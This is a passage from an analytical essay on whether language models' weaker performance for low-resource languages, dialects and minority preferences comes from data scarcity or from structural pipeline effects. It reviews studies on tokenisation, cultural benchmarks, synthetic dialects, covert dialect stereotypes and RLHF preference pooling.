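*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of being a single token from the effect of frequency. A tokenizer's vocabulary size is arbitrary. If it is 32,000, the 31,990th piece becomes a token, while a model reads what would have been the 32,010th as two smaller pieces. The two are nearly equally frequent in the tokenizer's sample and similar in other ways, so Lesci and colleagues compared the probability that a trained model gives to strings just inside and just outside the vocabulary. Economists use the same method, regression discontinuity, to compare pupils just above and just below a pass mark.

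Being a single token made a string up to 17 times more probable in models with fewer than 100 million weights, and about 2.7 times more probable at 850 million weights. A perfect model would show no difference, because how a tokenizer splits a word doesn't affect how likely people are to write it. The jump at the cut-off is therefore an effect of the pipeline, and it tends to hurt small groups, whose words are mostly split into several tokens. But the estimate comes mostly from small English models and applies only near the cut-off, so it may not hold for a Basque word that a tokenizer splits into five pieces.

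The finding that single tokens raise probability is compatible with the other study's finding that they go with poor recognition, because Lesci and colleagues averaged over all the contexts in which a string occurs. An ambiguous place name has its ordinary meaning in most of those contexts, so a model can predict the string well and still fail to recognize it as the name of a town. Researchers could test the tokenizer's role directly by comparing Arab place names just inside the vocabulary with those just outside it.

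### Counting strings is not counting places

The counts measure strings rather than mentions of places, so poor results for frequent names don't rule out scarcity. Suppose a village's name occurs two million times in Arabic web text, and one use in a thousand refers to the village. The string is among the most frequent names in the collection, yet the model was trained on only 2,000 mentions of the village. If one use in 100,000 refers to it, there are only 20. Part of the apparent structural effect may therefore be a scarcity of text that uses the name to refer to the place.

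Even 2,000 mentions may not be enough when the other sense is so common. Without context, the odds are 999 to 1 against the word meaning the village. If the surrounding words are 100 times as likely to appear around the village's name as around the ordinary word, the odds against the village are still about 10 to 1. An unambiguous name with the same 2,000 mentions can be identified without context.

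Adding text that mentions the village more often would change the starting odds. Adding more Arabic text in the same proportions would not, though it could teach the model to use context better. If the context fitted both meanings, some ambiguity would remain even with perfect training, and that part of the difficulty would be intrinsic. It is probably small in this test, because the posts generally give a human reader enough context to identify the name. Larger models also did better on ambiguous names, but even those with about 70 billion weights barely reached 70%, while most models came near 90% on unambiguous names.

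To find out how much of the gap is due to scarcity, researchers would have to sample sentences containing each name, count those that refer to the place, and plot accuracy against that count. If accuracy still differed between ambiguous and unambiguous names with equal numbers of these mentions, the difference would be structural. Naous and Xu already sampled 1,000 sentences for each of the most frequent names to record the names' parts of speech, so this kind of count is practical.

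Such counts would be more reliable for a model whose Arabic training text is public. The developers of models like Llama have not released theirs, so mC4 is only a stand-in. mC4 also has more English than Arabic, with 3.1 billion lines compared with 0.96 billion. Switching a question from Arabic to English therefore removes the ambiguity of a name but also moves the model to a language in which it was probably trained on far more text.

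### A difference in differences

The same problem affects any test that asks about local culture in two languages. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers of 31 languages wrote questions based on Wikipedia pages about local topics, and people translated the questions into English. Llama 3.1 405B scored 6.4 points higher in the original languages than in English, while the chat version of Mixtral 8x22B scored 5.4 points lower. A model may recall local facts best in the local language but also read that language poorly. These effects change the score difference in opposite directions, so the figures don't show how large either effect is.

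Hupkes and Bogoychev also ranked the languages by how well models answered each language's questions, once in the original language and once in English. The two rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.79), so most sets of questions that were hard in the original stayed hard in English. Bengali was an exception, moving from 26th place to 4th, which suggests that models struggled more with Bengali than with the content of the questions. Tagalog had the second-highest scores in the original languages, probably because its question writers produced a simpler set.

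Zhang and colleagues added a second comparison to cancel out language skill. They asked culturally neutral questions in both languages too, and calculated

knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, neutral questions).

The first bracket reflects both language skill and access to local knowledge. The second should reflect only language skill, so subtracting it from the first leaves the effect of access to local knowledge. Economists call this method difference in differences.

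The two sets of questions may not be equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues worked with abilities instead of raw accuracy. They assumed that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is a model's ability in one language on one kind of question, and b is the difficulty of the question, which stays the same in translation. A model that has a 70% chance on a certain neutral question in English would, after a loss of 1.22 in ability, have a 41% chance in the local language.

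| Languages, from lowest to highest resource level | Neutral questions | Cultural questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

Models always did better in English on neutral questions, while on cultural questions they did better in the local language mainly when it was Chinese or French. After correcting for language skill, the local language had an advantage almost everywhere. The size of that advantage was not clearly linked to the amount of text in the language (the correlation was −0.30 across 13 languages, which could easily be chance).

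A model's country of origin seems to matter more. The knowledge gap in Chinese was 0.70 larger for Chinese models than for other models, and the gap in Arabic was 0.60 larger for the two models from the United Arab Emirates. Their developers may have chosen text that covers local matters better, which would not show up in the total amount of text.

The local language's advantage could also reflect data scarcity in English. If English text rarely mentions a local fact, as Oji and colleagues found for Persian-related subjects, a model will do relatively better in the local language because the fact appears mostly in that language's text.

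The calculation assumes that weak language skill lowers a model's scores equally on both kinds of question. Losses in translation or exposure to the questions during training may make this assumption false. The neutral questions come from MMLU, an English test that has been online since 2020, and the cultural ones come from published local tests. A model that had seen the originals would do better on the neutral questions in English and on the cultural ones in the local language, which would produce a positive gap even if access were equal.

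The near-universal advantage of the local language is also weaker evidence than it seems. All the models answered the same cultural questions, only 75 for Polish and 73 for Japanese, so the result is closer to 13 separate findings than to hundreds.

The choice of scale also matters. Naous and Xu's figures for places allow a similar calculation, with Western places serving as the neutral questions. Switching from English to Arabic lowers Llama-3.3-70B's score by 17.9 percentage points on Arab places and 4.3 on Western ones, so Arabic seems to put Arab places at a disadvantage of 13.6 points. In log-odds, the scale that Zhang and colleagues use, the drops are 2.81 and 3.74, which gives Arab places an advantage of 0.92 in Arabic, close to the gaps in the table. This reversal depends heavily on the Western places that the model missed in English, which were only 0.11% of the total. Still, it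 shows that the two studies do not necessarily conflict. Percentage points better indicate how many errors Arabic speakers will see, while log-odds make it easier to compare tests of different difficulty.

### Communities with similar amounts of text

If scarcity of text in a language were the whole explanation, models should do about equally well on communities whose languages have similar amounts of text. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,191 riddles from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. Native speakers wrote the riddles in their own languages about subjects such as politics, sports and everyday life. In one German riddle, the solver has to name "the German 9/11". The answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November.

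Across 28 model configurations, accuracy was 37.0% for languages with at least 10 million pages in Common Crawl, 30.8% for those with 100,000 to 10 million, 18.0% for those with 10,000 to 100,000, and 12.7% for the rest. But accuracy also varied between communities within each level, with a standard deviation of 8 to 13 points. At the top level, the standard deviation is larger than the 6.2-point drop in average accuracy to the next level.

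Some of this spread comes from counting the wrong thing, as with the place names. Sudanese Arabic is at the top level because it is assigned the page count for all of Arabic, yet it was one of the eight hardest communities, possibly because few of those pages are about Sudan.

Other differences are harder to explain by the amount of text. Models solved 46.3% of the Chinese riddles from Singapore and 28.5% of those in simplified characters from China, although China surely produces far more Chinese text. The gap may instead come from how the riddles were written. Typically only one or two people wrote a community's riddles, and 46% of the writers who answered a survey had tested theirs on AI tools to adjust the difficulty. Models would score lower on riddles made harder this way, even if the community's culture were well documented.

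A statistical model of the results supports the same conclusion. Leaving aside differences between the AI models, the individual riddle accounted for about 60% of the variation in difficulty, the language for 24%, the community within a language for 13% and the topic for 2%. Because each community had so few writers, the 13% also includes differences in the writers' personal styles.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty came from the models' language skill. They gave five models English translations of riddles from five of the communities whose riddles were hardest, and accuracy rose from 22.1% to 32.4%. The same models solved about 69% of the riddles from communities with high-resource languages, so translation closed about a fifth of the gap between the two groups. Accuracy rose by 14 to 18 points for Buginese, Lumasaba and Yoruba riddles. It showed no detectable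 gain for Sudanese Arabic, as we would expect if the models read Arabic well enough but know little about Sudan.

Translation can also remove wordplay or clues that work only in the original language, so the estimate of a fifth may understate the role of language skill. The rest of the gap could come from facts the model never learned, failure to use facts it did learn, or harder riddles. To separate these causes, researchers could count how often each answer appears in a public training collection, as Li and colleagues did for dishes, and compare equally well-documented answers from different communities.

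Nguyen and colleagues estimated scarcity by checking how rare the words of each answer are in English. The odds of solving a riddle were about half as high when the answer contained a very rare word as when all its words were common. The answer to one Konkani riddle about a layered Christmas sweet is *bebinca*, a pudding from Goa. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both answered *kuswar*, the platter of Christmas sweets on which Goans serve it. But rarity in English is a crude measure of scarcity, because a word that hardly ever appears in English may be common in Konkani.

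## Dialects tested with the same content in two varieties

A riddle about Sudan and a riddle about Germany differ in both language and subject, so either could cause a gap between them. With dialects, researchers can keep the subject fixed, for example by stating the same arithmetic problem, with the same answer, in African American English and in standard English. The two varieties also share a script and most of their words and grammar. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, adds that comparing English with English avoids byte premiums.

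Far more text exists in a standard variety, the one that governments and schools use, than in the dialects around it, though the standard isn't simpler or more logical. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, examined 12 public training collections and found that African American English made up as little as 0.007% of the documents. Most of the automatic filters that developers use to remove toxic or low-quality text were also more likely to keep white mainstream English. Text in the standard can make up for some of this shortage in training a model, but how well that works should depend on how different the two varieties are.

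### Dialects made by rule

Real dialects differ from their standard in many ways at once, and developers rarely know how much dialect text a model has read. Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, therefore generated artificial dialects of seven languages. They made four kinds of change, each at a rate they could set:

- Sounds change depending on their neighbours, and the new sound resembles the old one, as *v* resembles *f*.
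- Common word endings turn into similar-sounding endings.
- Function words, such as "of" and "because", become distorted versions of themselves.
- Content words, such as nouns and verbs, give way to invented words that look plausible in the language.

Each change applies throughout the text, as a regular sound change would in a real language. In one of these dialects, the German "ins Weltall" ("into space") becomes "wange Weltall".

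The researchers tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7 billion weights, on translation into English, on choosing the right ending for a story, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared:

loss = (standard score − dialect score) ÷ (standard score − guessing score).

If a model chose the right ending for 80% of stories in the standard variety and 65% in the dialect, and guessing would give 50%, its accuracy above chance would be 50% lower in the dialect (15 points instead of 30).

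Average loss rose roughly linearly with the rate of change, at about the same pace on all three tasks. At the same rate, replacing content words did more damage than distorting function words. Changing every common ending caused an average loss of 50–70%, so the model could still get a good deal of information from the stems. Sound changes also caused steep losses, but their rate isn't comparable with the rate for words because a single sound change can alter many words.

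The kind of change that harms performance most per word may not cause the most errors in real dialects. Closely related varieties may differ in fewer than a fifth of their content words but in a large share of their function words. The model translated 27 of 70 sentences in Awadhi, a close relative of Hindi, almost perfectly. Most of the complete failures occurred where altered endings and function words were close together.

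Bafna and colleagues then estimated the same rates for real varieties from bilingual word lists. Losses followed similar trends, but were smaller than distance predicted for some varieties, such as Occitan and Iraqi Arabic. The model translated Galician better than Spanish, the standard in that comparison. The researchers suspect that its training data included some text in these varieties or, for Galician, perhaps the test itself. No model has been trained on an artificial dialect, so if a model does much better on a real dialect at the same distance, it has probably benefited from unrecorded training text or from words the dialect shares with other languages.

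The amount of training text in the standard variety also seems to matter. Losses were smaller for dialects of French and Spanish than for dialects of German, Arabic, Indonesian and Hindi, which had less text in BLOOMZ's training data. With so few languages, this could also reflect differences in grammar.

### Training on artificial dialects

If a model fails on a dialect because it has never seen this kind of variation, artificial examples might help. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) took 100,000 sentences in the standard language of each of six language families, together with their English translations. They altered the standard sentences by the same kinds of rules, fine-tuned translation models on the result, and tested the models on 49 real varieties. Some of these, such as Sicilian and Samoan, are separate languages rather than dialects. As controls, they fine-tuned other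 models on the unaltered sentences or on sentences with random changes to letters and words. They also tried replacing a dialect's function words with standard ones before translation, which requires a word list but no training.

The table gives BLEU scores for the model M2M-100 on varieties where it originally scored below 25. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

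| Family (standard) | Original score | Unaltered text | Random changes | Artificial dialects | Function words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (Italian) | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +11.5 | +8.0 |
| Indic (Hindi) | 12.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +5.0 | +12.0 |
| Creole (Haitian) | 5.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +2.7 | +3.7 |
| Turkic (Turkish) | 5.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Austronesian (Indonesian) | 10.8 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
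| Arabic (Standard Arabic) | 20.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

Artificial dialects more than doubled the Romance score without any real dialect text, while the controls made almost no difference. So part of a gap that seems to come from a shortage of dialect text can be closed without adding any, much as Turumtaev's change to the loss function helped a rare clone of English. But the method did little for varieties very close to the standard or very far from it, or for most varieties that the model already translated well.

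Replacing content words instead of function words raised the Indic score by only 0.3, even though changes to content words had been found to do more damage. The gain was small possibly because real related varieties differ more often in their function words, and because the dictionaries covered only a small part of the dialects' vocabulary. More complete dictionaries might make replacing content words more useful.

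Gains from synthetic dialect data can come simply from more data. In *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation*, Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita (2026) used a language model to rewrite standard sentences in dialect and a speech program to read them aloud. They then trained models on the recordings to translate speech into English. On real German dialect speech, the score rose from 22.4 to 32.5 BLEU. Adding the same amount of synthetic standard speech instead raised it to 31.6, so the dialect features accounted for only 0.9 of the 10.1 points. They added 0.9 points in Japanese and none in Chinese.

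The choice of metric can inflate the benefit as well. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, fine-tuned the same model on real or synthetic text in the dialects of five Korean regions and calculated

recovery = (score with synthetic text − original score) ÷ (score with real text − original score).

In translating dialect into standard Korean, the original model scored 50.7, the best synthetic version 69.5 and the version trained on real text 80.1, so synthetic text recovered 64% of the gain from real text. For writing in dialect, recovery was 72% when the output was compared with sentences from real dialect speakers. A metric that counts regional words gave higher figures of 92% for the amount of dialect and 119% for matching the right region, the second of which would mean that synthetic text was better than real text.

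The reason was that the rules for making the synthetic text could produce every word on the metric's list. When Han withheld a fifth of these words from the rules and scored the model on those words alone, recovery for the amount of dialect fell from 92% to 8%. Three measures that didn't use the list did not fall. The model had apparently learned to insert the listed words it saw in training, and the metric counted this as learning the dialect.

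The best synthetic version also used 26,600 training examples, compared with 8,600 real ones. With only 8,600 synthetic examples, recovery on recognising a speaker's region fell from 91% to 71%, so real text was more useful per example. DialUp is less open to Han's objection because it scored translations of real dialects against reference translations.

### The same questions in African American English

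For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven public tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers of the dialect checked that the rewritten questions sounded natural, and people who did not speak it checked that they kept the original numbers and conditions. Across 13 models, the average pass rate was 59.7% in standard English and 52.9% in African American English.

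| Model | All questions, standard | All questions, dialect | Planning, standard | Planning, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 94.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 87.9% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 78.3% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 76.2% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 39.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

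Planning questions account for about four fifths of GPT-4o's overall drop. Telling the model to reason step by step removed most of that drop, which suggests that it could understand many of the questions it had failed. But the same instruction widened GPT-4's gap from 6.7 to 11.5 points, so it isn't a general remedy.

The dialect was also harder for the models to predict. Llama-3.1-70B had a perplexity of 9.4 on the standard questions and 17.5 on the rewritten ones. To test whether this explained the drop in scores, Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard questions until they were as hard to predict as the rewritten ones. The larger models still did better on the misspelled questions than on the dialect. Adding grammatical features of African American English by rule also lowered scores, but less than the human rewriting did.

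One reason is that speakers changed wording as well as grammar, for example by writing "wrap it up" where the standard question used "encode". Rules that cover only well-known grammatical features therefore underestimate the loss on this dialect. Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky's invented words overestimate the loss, because a model cannot know any of them but may know many words of a real dialect.

Some of the drop may not be due to dialect. The original questions come from public tests that models may have seen in training, so any rewording could lower scores. Some rewrites may also be less clear than the originals, despite the checks. For example, one programming question included an instruction on what to name a function, and GPT-4o treated the rewritten instruction as a general statement. Testing a second set of rewrites in standard English would show how much rewording alone lowers scores.

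Yang reran the comparison on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and still found a gap in every model family. To test the tokenizer's role, Yang split the questions into single characters for nine smaller models. The gap widened in five and narrowed in four, so splitting words differently at inference does not reliably narrow it. This doesn't rule out a pipeline effect, because these models were trained with the usual tokenizer, and a model trained on single characters might behave differently.

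Yang also compared the weight changes that each question would cause if a model trained on it. The changes from the two versions of a question were less alike than those from two unrelated questions in standard English. This shows that a model would learn differently from the dialect, but not that the dialect is harder to learn from, as Yang concludes. In Schäfer and colleagues' even mix, the two cloned languages were equally hard but also caused very different weight changes.

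### Amount of text or distance from the standard

In *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023) compared translation quality for 30 dialects of seven languages. Models translated better when a dialect shared more words with the best-performing variety of its language (a correlation of 0.69 for translation into English and 0.48 for translation into the dialect). The number of speakers had little correlation with quality (−0.13 and 0.04). Speech recognition showed a similar pattern. The amount of training data had an effect that varied between models and languages.

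The method may make the link with distance look stronger than it is. The best-performing variety has perfect similarity to itself and no loss by definition, so including it would raise the correlation. But *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?* (2024) also found a strong correlation for speech when it placed dialects on a continuum. *Voices Unheard* (2024) found a counterexample when it fine-tuned models on Yorùbá dialects. The dialect closest to the standard did best, but Ìjèbú did better than Ìlàje even though Ìjèbú spelling is further from the standard.

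Scarcity can produce a gap that grows with a dialect's distance from the standard, so such a gap need not be structural. Suppose that two dialects have 1 million words of text each and their standard has 1 billion. If a word of standard text helps the model half as much as a word of the nearer dialect, the model has the equivalent of 501 million words for that dialect. If a word of standard text helps only a hundredth as much as a word of the more distant dialect, the model has the equivalent of 11 million. It will do worse on the distant dialect, even though both have equally little text and neither is harder to learn. Kantharuban and colleagues also think that distance matters because models are trained on so little dialect text.

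The distance between a dialect and the standard is also symmetric, so a model trained mostly on the dialect would presumably struggle with the standard, whereas intrinsic difficulty would affect only one of the varieties. A matched-data comparison could separate the effects of distance from intrinsic difficulty, but Lin and colleagues note that dialect text is hard to gather on a large scale.

Training text in the standard language helps least with words that exist only in the dialect. The models in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) correctly defined 4.24% of words from the dialect of Mainz, a German city, and the best, with 70 billion weights, defined 6.27%. The same models correctly defined 86.89% of English words. English is an easy comparison, and testing standard German words would better show how much of the gap is due to the dialect. Still,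 even a larger model can't infer a dialect word's meaning from related words if none exist.

### Understood but judged differently

Dialect speakers can also face a problem that has little to do with comprehension. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a linguistics experiment in which people hear the same content in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English and standard English, and measured the probability of various words after openings such as "A person who says this tends to be". One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English. Another set used unrelated tweets, since people who speak differently often talk about different things. The two sets gave similar results, and the researchers combined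 them.

No prompt mentioned race, but the adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the top five adjectives were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". They call the first set covert stereotypes and the second overt stereotypes. The covert ones most resembled those that Americans reported in a 1933 survey.

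The dialect also changed the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In hypothetical trials with a tweet as the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. No court would decide a case this way, but when two tweets were matched in content, only the wording could have caused a difference.

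Poor comprehension of African American English probably doesn't explain the stereotypes, because larger models predicted the dialect better yet showed stronger covert stereotypes and weaker overt ones. This trend is less certain for the largest models, because the sample sizes imply that the largest size class contained only one model. Hofmann and colleagues also tested text in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against unusual spelling could explain the results. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen, were enough to bring out the stereotypes.

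To test the effect of preference training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-3.5's overt associations averaged a favourable 1.05, significantly higher than GPT-3's. Its covert associations averaged −1.03, about the same as GPT-3's −1.15. Only the overt associations improved, so the gap between overt and covert stereotypes grew. They also write that human feedback is associated with stronger covert prejudice, but the difference in the strength of covert prejudice between these two models was not significant (p = 0.3).

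Later tests mostly confirm the covert bias but differ on what makes it worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs and asked three newer models to rate each tweet on 12 traits. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they rated standard English more favorably on nearly every trait, usually by a small to moderate amount. Showing both versions together increased the average effect in DeepSeek-V3 by 52%. The increase was not universal, and some other Llama models showed smaller effects side by side than Llama-3.1-8B did.

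Naming the dialect made the side-by-side bias worse in two of the three models. This seems to conflict with the positive overt stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found, but the two studies asked different questions. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled a particular tweet as African American English and asked about the tweet rather than its writer. The largest differences were in traits such as "articulation" and "sophistication", and may partly reflect how formal the translations were.

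In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the test to judgements about housing and to Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias related to both racial identity and the prestige of a variety.

A model can thus interpret a dialect correctly and still rank its speakers low. Hofmann and colleagues trace this to the training text, which includes parodies of African American English. Adding web text in the same proportions would also add parodies, so it could improve comprehension without changing the judgements. Text written by the dialect's speakers might weaken the associations, as a wider mix of stories did for the invented groups in Mun and colleagues' study, but the dialect experiments did not test this.

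Training a model directly to treat both varieties alike has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give each tweet in African American English the same score it had given the standard version. The average difference in scores shrank for about half of the traits but grew for others, and the improvement was less reliable when the model saw the two tweets side by side.

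## Minority values when preference data is unlimited

Unlike people who ask the same arithmetic question in different dialects, people who disagree about religion or about how blunt advice should be want different answers. A model that understands both sides perfectly may still give answers that suit only one. Unlimited human judgements would not fix this, because the usual form of preference training combines everyone's judgements into a single score for each answer.

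### From choices to scores

Annotators in RLHF choose the better of two answers, and the reward model turns these choices into a score r for each answer, usually with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the two scores are equal, annotators choose each answer half the time, and if A's score is 2.2 higher, they choose A nine times out of ten. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

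Next, developers train the language model to give answers with high scores, but penalize it for moving away from its starting point, usually a base model that they have already fine-tuned on example answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If this training finds the best possible compromise, then, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*,

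odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

The model stays close to its starting odds when β is large, but when β is small, even a slight difference in score can make one answer almost certain.

### A majority of 70%

Suppose that 70% of annotators belong to a group that chooses A with probability 0.9, and 30% to a group that chooses A with probability 0.1. The reward model doesn't know who made which choice, so it fits the pooled rate:

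0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The score difference that reproduces this rate is ln(0.66/0.34), which also happens to be about 0.66. With even starting odds, the model gives A 66% of the time if β is 1. If β is 0.1, the odds are e^6.6, about 760 to 1, and the model gives A 99.9% of the time.

More comparisons in the same proportions would only measure the 0.66 more precisely. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that for any number of groups, the best-fitting reward model with unlimited data reproduces the average of the groups' choice rates, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. They also prove that the pooled reward differs from each group's own reward by at least a certain amount, which is larger for small groups and for groups with distinctive preferences.

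Developers could instead give the two groups equal weight. The pooled rate would then be 0.5, the scores would be equal, and the model would give each answer half the time. The table shows how often the model gives the answer a person would have chosen.

| What the model does | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A 99.9% of the time (β = 0.1) | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Gives A 66% of the time (β = 1) | 63% | 37% | 55% |
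| Gives A 50% of the time (equal weights) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives A to the majority and B to the minority | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The gap between the groups disappears when both supply the same number of comparisons, so by definition it is a scarcity effect. But it depends on the minority's share of the data, not the amount. A minority that supplies 3 million of 10 million comparisons does as badly as one that supplies 300 of 1,000, and a developer can equalize the groups' weights without collecting more data. Even with equal weights, both groups remain 40 points below what they could have. This remaining loss is a pipeline effect because it comes from offering everyone the same mix of answers. Only a model whose answers depend on the user's group can avoid it.

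### What the pooled score measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the annotator's group or the instructions the annotator received. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others.

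With two answers, this amounts to majority rule, but with three it may not. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score although most people prefer A. If developers drop C from the comparisons, A wins, so the outcome for a minority can depend on whether the comparisons include an answer that nobody ranks first.

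The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from the extra text and 20% gain 50. Mentioning the grant would then benefit users by 9.2 units on average, yet it would lose 80% of comparisons. If the 20% gained only half a unit, the comparisons would be the same, but leaving the grant out would be right.

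Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same limit for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Other kinds of data could help, such as ratings of how much an answer matters to someone.

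Pooling is harmless when hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, because the reward model still ranks the answers by average benefit. Counting how strongly people feel could let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for when a model practically never gives the minority's answer, and they show that this can happen even if the reward model is perfect. One cause is a small β, as in the example. The other is the starting model. If it gives A 95% of the time, training with β = 1 raises this to 97%, well above the pooled rate of 66%. If it gives A only 5% of the time, training raises this to just 9%, and the majority does badly instead.

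Scarce pretraining text can therefore affect the outcome even when human judgements are unlimited. If few documents express a view, the starting model will seldom express it either, and a large β preserves this imbalance. A small β lets the scores override the starting odds but magnifies the majority's advantage, so no value of β solves both problems.

To see whether collapse occurs in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. The starting models usually assigned one answer a much higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more balanced. Differences in length may explain this, since every extra token makes a text less probable. But these probabilities compare two particular wordings, and thousands of wordings can express the same opinion. A model could therefore strongly favour one text and still express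 both opinions often.

Their remedy replaces the penalty for leaving the starting point with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The best policy then has odds of e^(r_A − r_B) for A over B, which match the pooled rate whatever the starting odds. Applying the bonus to all possible texts made OPT-1.3B produce nonsense, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. A second version applies the bonus only to answers that the starting model finds plausible. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, it reduced the mismatch between the model's odds and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B.

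A model that matches the pooled rate, answering 66% one way and 34% the other, gives a fair picture of opinion over many conversations. But a person who wants one piece of advice gets an answer chosen at random, and the table shows that this serves people worse on average than always giving A.

### Answers that annotators never see

People can only choose between the answers that developers show them, which usually come from the model itself. A view that the model expresses 1% of the time will appear in a set of four answers about 4% of the time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models and everyday requests. On average, only 15% of the sets of four contained an answer that reflected traditional values, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security first.

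When the researchers asked a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%. With standard training methods, models then learned all the tested values better, and this prompt worked better than ordinary sampling from all 21 models. The models could evidently express these values but seldom did so without being asked. GPT-4o sorted the answers by value and agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, but an error of that size can't explain the difference.

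This failure is easy to misdiagnose. A developer who sees that the reward model has not learned a minority's preferences might recruit more annotators from that minority, but the new annotators would still be choosing among the same four similar answers.

### Disagreement or indecision

A pooled rate of 0.66 for answer A could mean that there are two groups with different preferences, or that everyone finds the choice hard and picks A 66% of the time. In the second case, there is no minority to protect. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two answers cannot distinguish these cases at any sample size.

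Asking the same people twice can show whether they stably disagree with each other or are each undecided. In the example, two randomly chosen people disagree 45% of the time (2 × 0.66 × 0.34). If each person chooses at their group's rate, someone asked twice gives two different answers only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In a population where everyone is equally undecided, both figures would be 45%. The gap between the two figures measures stable disagreement if the second choice is independent of the first. People who remember their first choice and repeat it will look more decided than they are.

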